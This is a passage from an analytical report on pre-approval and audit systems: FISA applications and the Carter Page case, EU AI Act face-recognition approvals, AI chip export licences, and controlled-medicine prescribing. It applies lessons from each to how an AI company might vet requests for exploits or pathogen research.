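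Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the next stage in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Walton, 2013). The government normally sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge may be ready to sign, or may want more facts, an order that expires sooner, or regular reports on how the FBI uses the order. The staff lawyer tells the government, which can then change the application or drop it before filing the final version. This makes it harder to judge the court by its approval rate.

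If the judge holds a hearing, a Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency attend, but nobody speaks for the target. Walton wrote that FISA gave the court no way to invite outside views. An outsider had contested a government directive on its merits only once, when Yahoo refused in 2007 to comply with one it had received. Yahoo was not the target of the surveillance.

The telephone calls can reveal a weak legal argument or an obvious gap in the facts. They are less useful for detecting a false statement, because the person answering works for the applicant.

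Defendants in ordinary cases can usually read the affidavit later, but most FISA targets never learn that they were targets. The government must notify them only if it intends to use the evidence against them, and even then they don't normally see the application. Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, told a Senate committee that FISA orders had not faced the kind of later court challenge that criminal warrants can. In *United States v. Daoud* (2014), Judge Ilana Rovner pointed out that this makes the *Franks* rule difficult to apply, because defendants must show that the application contained a falsehood without being able to see it.

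### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page had been an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia and monitored him under FISA from October 2016 to September 2017, under a first order and three renewals. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) is based on more than a million documents and interviews with over 100 witnesses. The case is a severe test of the procedure because it received more attention than usual. Several senior Justice Department officials read the first application, and a different judge approved each of the four.

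In August 2016, according to Horowitz, FBI lawyers thought the evidence was a "close call", and the FBI did not apply for a warrant. In September, the team received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. A research firm had hired him to look into Trump's links with Russia, and someone associated with the Democratic Party had hired the firm. The allegation that Page was coordinating with the Russian government on the election rested entirely on Steele's reports. The FBI had not corroborated the specific claims about Page when it used them, and the investigators found that it never did.

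The first application contained seven significant errors and omissions. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who handled Steele told the investigators that only some of it had been corroborated and that no criminal proceeding had used it. The Woods Procedures required someone to show him the sentence, but nobody did, and he would not have approved it. The FBI also left out statements it had recorded in which Page told an informant that he had not met two Russians whom Steele said he had met.

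The most revealing omission was that Page had been an approved "operational contact" for another US government agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer, and the FBI presented those dealings to the court as grounds for suspicion. In September 2016, the Justice Department lawyer who drafted the application had asked the FBI agent about Page's relationship with the agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had told the FBI otherwise a month earlier.

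The FBI repeated all seven errors in the renewals and added ten more. In January 2017, Steele's main source told the FBI things that contradicted important parts of Steele's reports. In later applications, the FBI said only that it had met the source and found the person "truthful and cooperative", which gave the impression that the source had supported the reports. Before the last renewal, an agent asked for a definite answer on whether Page had been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from that agency and forwarded it to the agent, who then signed the application. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

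The investigators found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the orders, or that the agents had misled the court on purpose, but they also said that they had not received satisfactory explanations. They declined to guess whether the judges would have refused if they had known everything. The Justice Department later told the court that two of the renewals had lacked probable cause (Orpett and Wittes, 2021, *The FBI's FISA Mess*), so those two were false approvals by the applicant's own admission.

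It is hard to see what the judges could have done differently with the papers they had. They were independent and their staff had reviewed the drafts, but the papers made the facts look stronger than they were. Under the break-even rule, the share of harm that approval stops, s, depends partly on how many bad requests can be recognized from the requester's own description. An AI company that asks the tester in request A for a signed contract relies on the tester in the same way. But unlike a judge considering a secret search, who cannot telephone the target, the company can telephone the client, using a number it has looked up itself.

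### Twenty-nine more applications

The Page case might have been exceptional, so the Inspector General looked at others. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) covers a sample of 29 applications from eight FBI field offices, which had submitted more than 700 over five years. The auditors set out to compare each application with its Woods file, but the FBI couldn't find four of the files and didn't know whether three of them had ever existed. The other 25 applications all had problems, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst one.

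The FBI and the Justice Department then checked the 29 applications themselves. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, they reported 209 errors to the court, four of which they considered material, meaning relevant to whether there was probable cause.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The FBI wrote that the target had expressed support for an organization, but not that the target had done so to provoke law enforcement |
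| Differs from the source document | 93 | The target returned from a country on a different continent from the one named |
| Wrong date | 42 | The application put a review of records in November 2015, not July |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" in place of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The FBI credited a family member with information that the file traced only to an informant |
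| Wrong source named | 15 | The FBI attributed an informant's report to a search of social media |

In another 209 places, the Woods file lacked adequate support, but the FBI found that support elsewhere. The FBI also checked its files for more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183 of them were missing or incomplete.

Orpett and Wittes argue that these results are much less alarming than they sound. Most of the mistakes were technical, and the Justice Department concluded that none, including the four material ones, had affected the finding of probable cause. They are right that a mistyped quotation doesn't mislead a judge, but they understate the problem of missing files. They put it at 0.03% of applications, when 183 out of 7,000 is about 2.6%.

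A more serious weakness is that these checks tested whether the facts in an application had support, but were not designed to find facts that the FBI had left out. At least 12 of the 17 errors in the Page applications were omissions, and a perfect Woods file would not have revealed most of them. For informants' claims, the Woods Procedures also required the agent to prove only that the application reported them accurately, so a false rumour could pass if the agent copied it correctly.

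The Justice Department decided which errors in its own applications were material. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment rather than at random, so nobody can calculate an error rate for all 7,000 from them.

The FBI could have discovered much of this earlier. Horowitz's team obtained 34 past reports by FBI and Justice Department lawyers, who had checked 42 applications from the same eight offices after the court approved them. The lawyers had found about 390 problems in 39 of the 42, even though the offices knew in advance which applications would be checked. FBI headquarters tracked its own lawyers' reports only to make sure that each office had done its review.

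### Getting the missing facts to the judge

One remedy is to have someone argue against the government before the judge. In 2015, Congress required the court to maintain a panel of outside experts, called amici curiae or "friends of the court", and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. Amici are closer to a real adversary than the Woods Procedures, which the *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020), from the Reiss Center at New York University's law school, describes as an internal substitute for the missing adversary.

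No amicus took part in the Page applications. An amicus might have pressed the court about Steele's motives, but a Justice Department lawyer had already raised them. The result was a footnote in which the FBI "speculates" that Steele's client wanted material to discredit the campaign. An amicus who reads only the application knows no more about the facts than the judge does. Discovering Page's work for the other agency would have required access to the FBI's files and enough time to read them.

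As Orpett and Wittes describe, the court did appoint an amicus after the scandal. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, assessed the FBI's plan to reform its procedures, and the government accepted most of his additional recommendations. Checking a procedure once takes less work than checking every application, and a better procedure improves all of them.

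The FBI also changed who swears that an application is true. Until July 2021, a manager at headquarters did this, usually without close knowledge of the case. Since then, the agent in charge of the case has normally done it. Horowitz had also recommended that the request form ask agents for facts that weaken their case. This is sensible because some agents told investigators they had not thought the missing information was significant. A direct question helps with that kind of mistake, but it does little to stop someone who is willing to alter an email.

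A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, required sworn statements for the facts in applications. It also required renewals to go, where practicable, to the judge who approved the original order. In the Page case, a different judge had reviewed each renewal, so no judge could compare the FBI's latest account with their memory of the previous one.

File audits address omissions most directly. In May 2020, Justice Department lawyers began sampling applications and searching for relevant facts that the FBI had left out. They also planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications they would check in their regular accuracy reviews. Reviews for missing facts take too long to cover every application, and they come after the court has approved the surveillance. But the auditors can compare the application with the rest of the file, which the judge never sees.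 An AI company that approves requests on the basis of documents could likewise pick a few approved requests each month and check the documents with the people who supposedly signed them.

### Prior review in Europe

The European Union's highest court has developed its own rule on when police need advance permission. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that a court or an independent administrative body must normally review a request before the authorities can access stored phone traffic and location data. In *Prokuratuur*, the Estonian case about prosecutors, it explained what "independent" means. In *Landeck* (2024), it extended prior review to police seeking access to the data on a suspect's phone.

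*La Quadrature du Net* (2024), another of its cases, is more useful for request B. A French agency collected the internet addresses of people who shared pirated films and music, and wanted their names. The court allowed this without prior review as long as officials learned little about anyone's private life, but required review before they linked a name with further data that could reveal a lot about the person. It therefore considered what officials learn by combining data as well as how they obtained each piece. The review also could not be entirely automated, because someone has to weigh the investigation against the person's rights. Under that ruling, a classifier could help the approver but not replace them.

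Britain uses a "double lock" for its most intrusive powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister first decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision before the warrant takes effect, except in urgent cases. The commissioner applies the principles that courts use to review government decisions. Critics feared that commissioners would therefore block only absurd decisions, but the commissioners said in 2018 that they would properly examine necessity and proportionality.

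The minister and the commissioner read the same agency's application, so the commissioner's review adds independence but not necessarily information. The Page application also passed several reviews inside the government, all based on the same false facts. Britain partly addresses this problem by having the commissioners' office inspect the agencies' records afterwards. Commissioners can learn from the inspectors whether an agency's applications match its files.

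British warrants for large databases also differ from American warrants. Bulk personal datasets mostly concern people of no interest to the intelligence services. The warrant covers the dataset and specifies the purposes for which analysts may examine it, but a judge doesn't approve each search. For request B, a similar warrant would limit what the police could use the tool for but let the analyst choose whom to profile.

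### The EU's approval rules for face recognition

The EU's AI Act is unusual in requiring something like a warrant for a use of AI. The requirement applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, usually without their active involvement. Article 5 covers live identification by police in public places, and Article 26 covers police searches of recordings.

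| | Live (Article 5) | Recorded (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes | A targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime |
| Who approves | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority, subject to review by a court |
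| Limits | Only what is strictly necessary in time, place and persons | Only what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific crime |
| Exceptions | Emergency approval | Emergency approval, and the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The rules for live use come close to requiring a warrant. Police must make a reasoned request, and the approver must see objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and report each use to two regulators. If the approver rejects an emergency use, police must stop at once and delete the results. Under both articles, the authorities may not make a decision that harms someone legally based solely on the software's output.

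The rules for recordings are looser. Article 26 doesn't require an administrative approver to be independent, and it has a wide exception for identifying a possible suspect. If a camera records a robbery, police can run the robber's face through a database to get a name without anyone's approval, which may be what they most often want to do.

These rules for recordings don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the date for high-risk systems of this kind, including those used by the police, from August 2026 to December 2027. The main prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Police therefore already need approval under the Act to recognize a face in live video, but not yet in a recording, although national law may still require approval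 for recordings.

Each country decides whether to permit live identification. Before its police can use the exceptions, a country must pass a law with detailed rules on who may approve a request and how. That law may be stricter than the Act. The provisions on police use don't bind Ireland or Denmark, which have special arrangements for EU law on policing.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law, aimed at Pride marches, that let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned gathering. Attending one was a minor offence, far below the serious crimes for which Article 5 permits live identification, and civil-liberties groups argued that the law broke the Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police compare the images. To prevent evasion, the Act counts identification after a short delay as live, but it doesn't specify how short the delay must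 be.

Request B falls outside both articles because the analyst builds the profile without face recognition. The police would need approval under the Act to pick a man out of a crowd by his face, but these articles would not require approval for a profile of everywhere he had been that month.

The 2026 amendment also lets the EU's AI Office inspect the premises of certain AI companies, but the office must apply for a court's permission where national law requires it. The judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask the office to explain its suspicions. But the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the office's case file. Because the company knows about the inspection, it can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice afterwards.

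## Approval by licence: exports and controlled medicines

The FISA court gets few enough applications for a lawyer to analyse each one before the judge sees it. Licensing systems handle far more decisions. The US Commerce Department considered roughly 40,000 export licence applications a year in the early 2020s, and American pharmacies filled about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Government officials decide on each export application, but for medicines the government licenses doctors and pharmacists and lets them decide on individual prescriptions.

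### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter first classifies the item by finding its code on the bureau's control list. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Exporters can ship an ordinary laptop to most countries without a licence, but not an advanced AI chip.

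The exporter must also consider who will use the item and for what. An item that can normally be exported without a licence needs one if the exporter knows that it will go into a missile program, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, the bureau's list of organizations it considers a security risk. Exporters can't avoid this duty by not asking about the item's use, because the rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The bureau publishes warning signs, such as a customer who knows little about an expensive product but turns down the training that comes with it.

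The departments of State, Defense and Energy can review an application alongside the bureau. Disagreements go up to more senior officials and, in theory, to the president. The licence names the buyer, the item, the quantity and the use, so it has much of the particularity of a warrant. It can also carry end-use conditions, such as a ban on resale without permission.

Exporters can often skip the licence application when the buyer is trusted. Under one exception, they may send many controlled items to close US allies without a licence if the buyer first accepts certain conditions in writing. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a similar program for data centres, which let foreign operators that the bureau had approved receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Verified access to an AI model follows the same principle.

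The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, received one in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips. It received another in April 2025 about the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion after the second letter, mostly for chips it could no longer sell in China. A letter takes effect much faster than a new rule, but the public cannot comment on it first, and a competitor with a similar product may keep selling until it gets its own letter.

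After shipment, US officers posted abroad visit some buyers to check whether the goods are where the licence says they should be. In China, the government has to arrange these visits.

### Selling chips to Tencent

On 19 December 2025, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200 chips to one Chinese company, Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption in January 2026 with case-by-case review for some chips, and the Commerce Department said in November that its H200 licensing still follows this rule.

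To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. This is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The chip must also stay below a limit on how fast it moves data to and from memory, which the H200 does. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score far too high, so the bureau would still presume that it should refuse a licence to supply them to Tencent.

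If Tencent wanted the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, the bureau would again presume refusal, because the new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Tencent couldn't avoid the licence by using a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips go. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

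Nvidia must then certify a long list of facts, including that the sale will not make American customers wait longer. Its total H200 exports to China and Macau, measured in computing power, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia must also certify that the chips are not for military use or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Because Tencent rents computing power to other companies, the bureau also requires Nvidia to obtain a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and a description of how Tencent screens its customers. For a large Chinese cloud company, a complete list could be very long and soon out of date. Tencent also needs the bureau's agreement before it passes the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) to a user the application didn't name.

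Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in Nvidia or Tencent, or gain from the export beyond its fee. The test is a proper outside check, but only of the chip's performance, which is the easiest fact to establish because thousands of customers already own the chip. Tencent supplies the more doubtful information, about who will use the chips and for what, and Nvidia passes it on. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

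The bureau approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that listing doesn't by itself block a licence, because the export rules define military users separately. J News Network reports that 21 applications covered all 879,868 chips approved for Chinese buyers, an average of about 42,000 per application. An official reviewing an application of that size could not have looked closely at how each chip would be used.

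Few of these chips arrived. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, none had by mid-May 2026, and the Chinese government had told its technology companies to wait. In July, a US official told Congress that "very few" had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Tencent and ByteDance had each received 10,000 by August, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Moon's (2026) *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The main obstacle after approval seems to have been China's own government, so if the approvals were a mistake, the US licensing system did little to limit the damage.

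### Does the licensing office gain from saying yes?

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow these sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The fee goes to the government that employs the licensing officials, but the officials don't keep any of it, unlike the Georgia justice of the peace who earned $5 for each warrant.

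They also answer to political superiors who may want a particular result. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on its latest chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Review by several departments may protect against one careless or biased official, but it gives much less protection when the president has already announced the outcome.

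Outsiders can rarely judge whether such pressure changed a decision, because US law normally keeps licence applications confidential. The Tencent figures became public only when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a special power to release them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export law.

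### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can train a model on an H200 chip without owning it, by renting one in another country and using it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that the data centre provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

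"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked buildings.

The licence requirement can also apply after delivery. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 5,000 chips for Norwegian customers and two years later agrees to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. That change of use can require a licence even though the original sale didn't. The approver in request A has a similar problem, since the tester may use an exploit properly this week and then use it against someone else next month.

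The new rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. This makes sense because such systems pose little military threat. But the same chips can also train language models, so an operator relying on the exemption needs to know what its customers are using them for.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department introduced the rule without first asking for public comment. Exporters can comment now, but they already have to comply.

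### Medicines: approval by professionals

US drug law also begins by classifying the item. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 divides drugs that people may misuse into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and doctors can't prescribe them. Schedule II includes oxycodone and fentanyl, which have medical uses but are highly addictive. Patients need a new prescription for each supply of a Schedule II drug, but they can refill a Schedule III or IV prescription up to five times within six months. Schedule V covers the drugs with the lowest risk, such as some cough medicines with codeine.

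Everyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses controlled medicines must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), unless an exemption applies. About two million people and businesses have registered. The DEA can revoke a registration, which may put a pharmacy out of business. Registration works like verified access, so someone still has to decide whether a particular patient should get a particular drug.

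The prescriber makes that decision. A prescription names the patient, the drug, the strength and the quantity, and the prescriber must have a legitimate medical purpose for it. Unlike a FISA judge, a doctor can question and examine the person concerned before deciding. However, the doctor may also earn a fee from the visit. At the "pill mills" that spread through Florida in the 2000s, doctors took cash from many patients and gave nearly all of them opioids.

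The pharmacist provides a second approval. Federal rules give the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility" for making sure a prescription is proper, so a doctor's signature is not a complete defence for the pharmacist. A pharmacist should be suspicious if, for example, several people drive for hours to collect identical prescriptions from the same doctor and pay in cash. In 2012 the DEA revoked the registrations of two CVS pharmacies in Sanford, Florida, whose pharmacists had filled prescriptions despite signs like these.

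In an emergency, a doctor can authorize a Schedule II drug by telephone. The pharmacist may supply only enough for the emergency, and the doctor must send a written prescription within seven days. If it doesn't arrive, the pharmacist must report the doctor to the DEA. This differs from a court's emergency approval because the written confirmation comes from the doctor who made the call, not someone independent.

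### Does anyone look at the database?

A doctor examining a patient can't see what other doctors have prescribed. States therefore set up prescription drug monitoring programs, databases of the controlled drugs pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. A doctor can check the database before prescribing and see, for example, that the patient already got oxycodone from three other doctors this month. But few doctors checked the early databases, and some states later made checking compulsory.

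The economists Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey (2018) measured the difference in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*. They used 2007 to 2013 claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled Americans. They compared the change in opioid use in states that introduced a database, or a duty to check it, with the change over the same period in states that didn't. This removes the effect of national trends, as long as opioid use would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups of states.

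Where doctors had to check the database, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Databases that doctors did not have to check had no measurable effect. The effects were larger in states that required checks in many circumstances than in states that required them only when a doctor was already suspicious. This is unsurprising, because a suspicious doctor has less need of the database.

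These reductions are modest. If 1,000 patients had been using five or more prescribers, about 920 would still have done so after the change. Insurance claims omit drugs bought with cash, so some of the apparent improvement could come from patients switching to cash. Results from Medicare may not hold for younger people.

*Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse* (Grecu, Dave and Saffer, 2019) partly answers the last two objections. It counted admissions to addiction treatment and deaths instead of insurance claims. It too found that a database alone had little effect but that abuse fell when checking was compulsory, generally most among people aged 18 to 24. However, Kim (2021) found that compulsory checking was followed by more heroin deaths, which suggests that some people who could no longer get pills turned to a more dangerous drug.

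Researchers' usual sources also disagree about when each state's program began, sometimes by years (Horwitz et al., 2018). A study that uses the wrong date may credit a program with a change that came before it, or miss a change that the program caused.

Doctors prescribed fewer opioids once they had to check the database, but only partly because of what they found there. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2024) studied Kentucky, which made checking compulsory in 2012, and looked separately at patients who had not recently taken opioids. The database contains nothing alarming about these patients, yet doctors prescribed less to them too, apparently because checking was a nuisance. The paper attributed a large part of the total decline to this hassle. Some of the lost prescriptions may have been unnecessary, but others would have helped people in pain.

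An AI company that required a database check before each exploit should expect the same mixture. To find out how many honest testers the check had deterred, the company could look at users with nothing suspicious in the database, as the Kentucky study did.

### The orders that distributors kept filling

Wholesale distributors deliver the drugs from factories to pharmacies. Since 1971, federal rules have required distributors to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or departs substantially from the normal pattern. For example, a pharmacy in a town of 400 people should not need as many opioids as one in the middle of Chicago.

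Distributors and manufacturers also report their opioid shipments to a DEA database called ARCOS. The public saw little of it until 2019, when *The Washington Post* and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper won a court fight for the records. The *Post* counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped between 2006 and 2012, with annual shipments rising from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. Six companies distributed about three-quarters of the pills.

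The national figures don't prove that any particular order was improper, but some local figures are hard to explain innocently. Using DEA shipment data, Eric Eyre (2016) of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reported that distributors sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 392 people. That is about 31 pills a day for each resident. Many customers came from elsewhere, which was also a warning sign.

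Distributors had a duty to report suspicious orders, but according to the Justice Department, McKesson, one of the largest, reported 16 of the more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances it filled in Colorado between 2008 and 2013. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle similar complaints, and it paid another $150 million in 2017.

Distributors made money by filling orders, so they lost money each time they stopped one. Many also acted as though their only duty was to report, and some sent the DEA lists of large orders after shipping the drugs. This turned what could have been a check before shipping into a weak audit afterwards. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court confirmed that a distributor must either refuse a suspicious order or investigate it and resolve the suspicion before shipping. Masters had software that held unusual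 orders, but its staff filled many of them without a real investigation and reduced or deleted others so that there was nothing to report.

The DEA did little with the reports it received. The Justice Department's Inspector General found in 2019 that only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors were sending reports to the agency's central database of suspicious orders. Others sent theirs to local DEA offices, and staff elsewhere couldn't easily see them. The DEA also sets a yearly production limit for each drug, and it raised the limit for oxycodone by about 400% between 2002 and 2013.

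Distributors answer that they only delivered what licensed pharmacies had ordered to fill prescriptions from licensed doctors. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted much of this argument in 2022. He found that doctors acting in good faith had driven the volume, and that distributors couldn't second-guess them. An appeals court reversed his judgment in 2025. The distributors have a point, since they never meet the patient and can't tell whether a single prescription is proper. But they could see that the total volume was absurd, which neither an honest doctor nor the patient could see. That is why the rule required them to report patterns.

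### Who knows, who pays and who sees the pattern

| | Export licences | Controlled medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the requester | The exporter, who deals with the buyer, and officials with access to intelligence | The doctor, who examines the patient |
| Pays for a wrong approval | The public, and the exporter if it lied or broke the conditions | The patient and the public, and the professionals or companies if a case against them succeeds |
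| Sees many requests together | The bureau, for licensed sales | The state database for each patient, and the DEA for each pharmacy |

Shavell's condition about knowledge favours leaving most medical decisions to the doctor, who knows more than a DEA official about why a patient's back hurts. For exports, though, government spies may have learned that a buyer is secretly working for an army, which the exporter has no way to discover. Government review is therefore most useful when the important facts are secret, and delegation when an examination will reveal them.

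Neither system automatically makes anyone liable for all the harm a mistaken approval causes. A licensing official who approves the wrong chip sale loses nothing personally. The three largest drug distributors agreed in 2021 to pay state and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years, long after the pills had gone out. The companies could afford the settlement, but the prospect of paying hadn't made them careful, perhaps because for years the penalties were so small compared with their sales.

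A complete record is also not enough. ARCOS contained the Kermit shipments while they were happening, and state databases contained patients' histories while doctors weren't checking them. Each distributor knew only its own sales, so a pharmacy could split a large order among several distributors. A 2018 law required the DEA to share more of this information with distributors. The export bureau knows a lot about applications but little about what happens afterwards, when a buyer can resell chips or rent them to someone else.

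### A licence or a prescription for requests A and C

Export law already covers some of the tools in request A. Since 2022, US rules have required a licence to send certain buyers software specially designed to create, control or deliver programs that break into computers. The rules exempt people who share details of a flaw to get it fixed, because security researchers had warned that an earlier proposal would delay repairs. A general-purpose AI model that can write exploits does not fit this category well, because it was not specially designed for that purpose.

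An AI company could still use this method. It would classify the exploit by the damage it could do, approve it for one named server only, and ask the client afterwards to confirm that the work took place. But sending each application to several government departments would make little sense, because a test may be due to start within days and the government usually has no secret information about a client such as a local accounting firm that wants its website tested.

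Delegation suits request A better. A registered senior tester could sign for each exploit, as a doctor signs a prescription, and would lose the registration for signing a false one. The AI company, like a pharmacist, would have its own duty to refuse. If an account asked for exploits against forty unrelated companies in a week, the signature should not be enough. Several AI companies could also share a database of approved requests, so that someone whom one company had refused couldn't simply try the next. Thieves would want that database because it would list which companies have which weaknesses. Some testers would probably sign anything for a fee, as the pill-mill doctors did.

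Request C, the pathogen work, has more in common with an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same US laboratory. The rules therefore already require a licence for some answers, although they exempt published information and much basic research. A government may also know that an applicant has links to a weapons program, which an AI company would struggle to find out.

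The government knows less about whether the experiment makes scientific sense. American institutions that do certain kinds of genetic research already have biosafety committees to review it, and at least two members must come from outside the institution. Such a committee could act as the prescriber for request C, while officials check the applicant against secret information. It would not be fully independent, because most of its members would work for the institution that wants the research done.

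The AI company would have the distributor's responsibility as well as the pharmacist's, because it sees requests from many institutions. Ten biologists might each have approval for one harmless-looking step, and only the company could notice that the steps fit together. It would need to give someone the job of looking for such patterns and the authority to stop the next answer when a pattern looked wrong.

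### An answer can be copied

Limits on quantity limit the harm from a false approval of pills or chips, because a patient who swallows a pill can't pass it on and a chip can do only so much work in a day. If the bureau wrongly approves 10,000 chips, the buyer gets only those 10,000, but a user who gets one exploit through an AI company's false approval can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same evening. In the break-even rule, H therefore has to include the harm done by everyone who later gets a copy.

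No one can take the answer back either. An export officer can visit a data centre and count the chips, and the government can stop the next shipment. The condition on model weights in the Tencent licence is harder to enforce because weights are a file, and Tencent could send a copy to an undisclosed user and still have the original when the officer arrives. The January 2025 rule that gave model weights their own category on the control list would have been hard to enforce for the same reason. The bureau never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category.

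An exploit can't be recalled, but the software's maker can sometimes fix the flaw it uses. After that, the exploit works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. An approver could therefore require the tester to report any new flaw to the maker within a few days, which would shorten the time a stolen copy of the exploit stays useful. Instructions that help someone make a pathogen more dangerous have no such quick fix.

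Request C is like a prescription in one way, since the user will probably come back. Laboratory work goes wrong, and someone who needs months to finish it is likely to have more questions. The AI company can refuse a later question even if it was wrong to answer the earlier ones, just as a doctor can decline to write the next prescription. Refusing helps less if the user has already learned enough, or can ask another company that doesn't know about the earlier questions.

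## Audit after the fact: what logs reveal and what they miss

The opioid shipments to Kermit, West Virginia, showed that an audit needs more than a complete log. It also needs a standard for telling proper entries from improper ones, a reviewer with time to apply that standard, and consequences for people who violate it.

The FBI searches foreigners' intercepted messages for information about Americans, and it has spent years trying to get the oversight of these searches right. In 2021, auditors checked only a sample of them. By 2024, a lawyer had to approve each search in advance, and auditors reviewed them all.

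### Looking for Americans in foreigners' messages

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies order American phone and internet companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community-run news site anoni.net. When a target emails someone in Ohio, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives data only on the targets relevant to its own national security investigations, about 3% of the total.

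An FBI analyst can then search this data for a particular American by name, phone number or email address. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because the FBI can read an American's messages without the court order it would need to intercept them directly. "American" here includes permanent residents and US companies.

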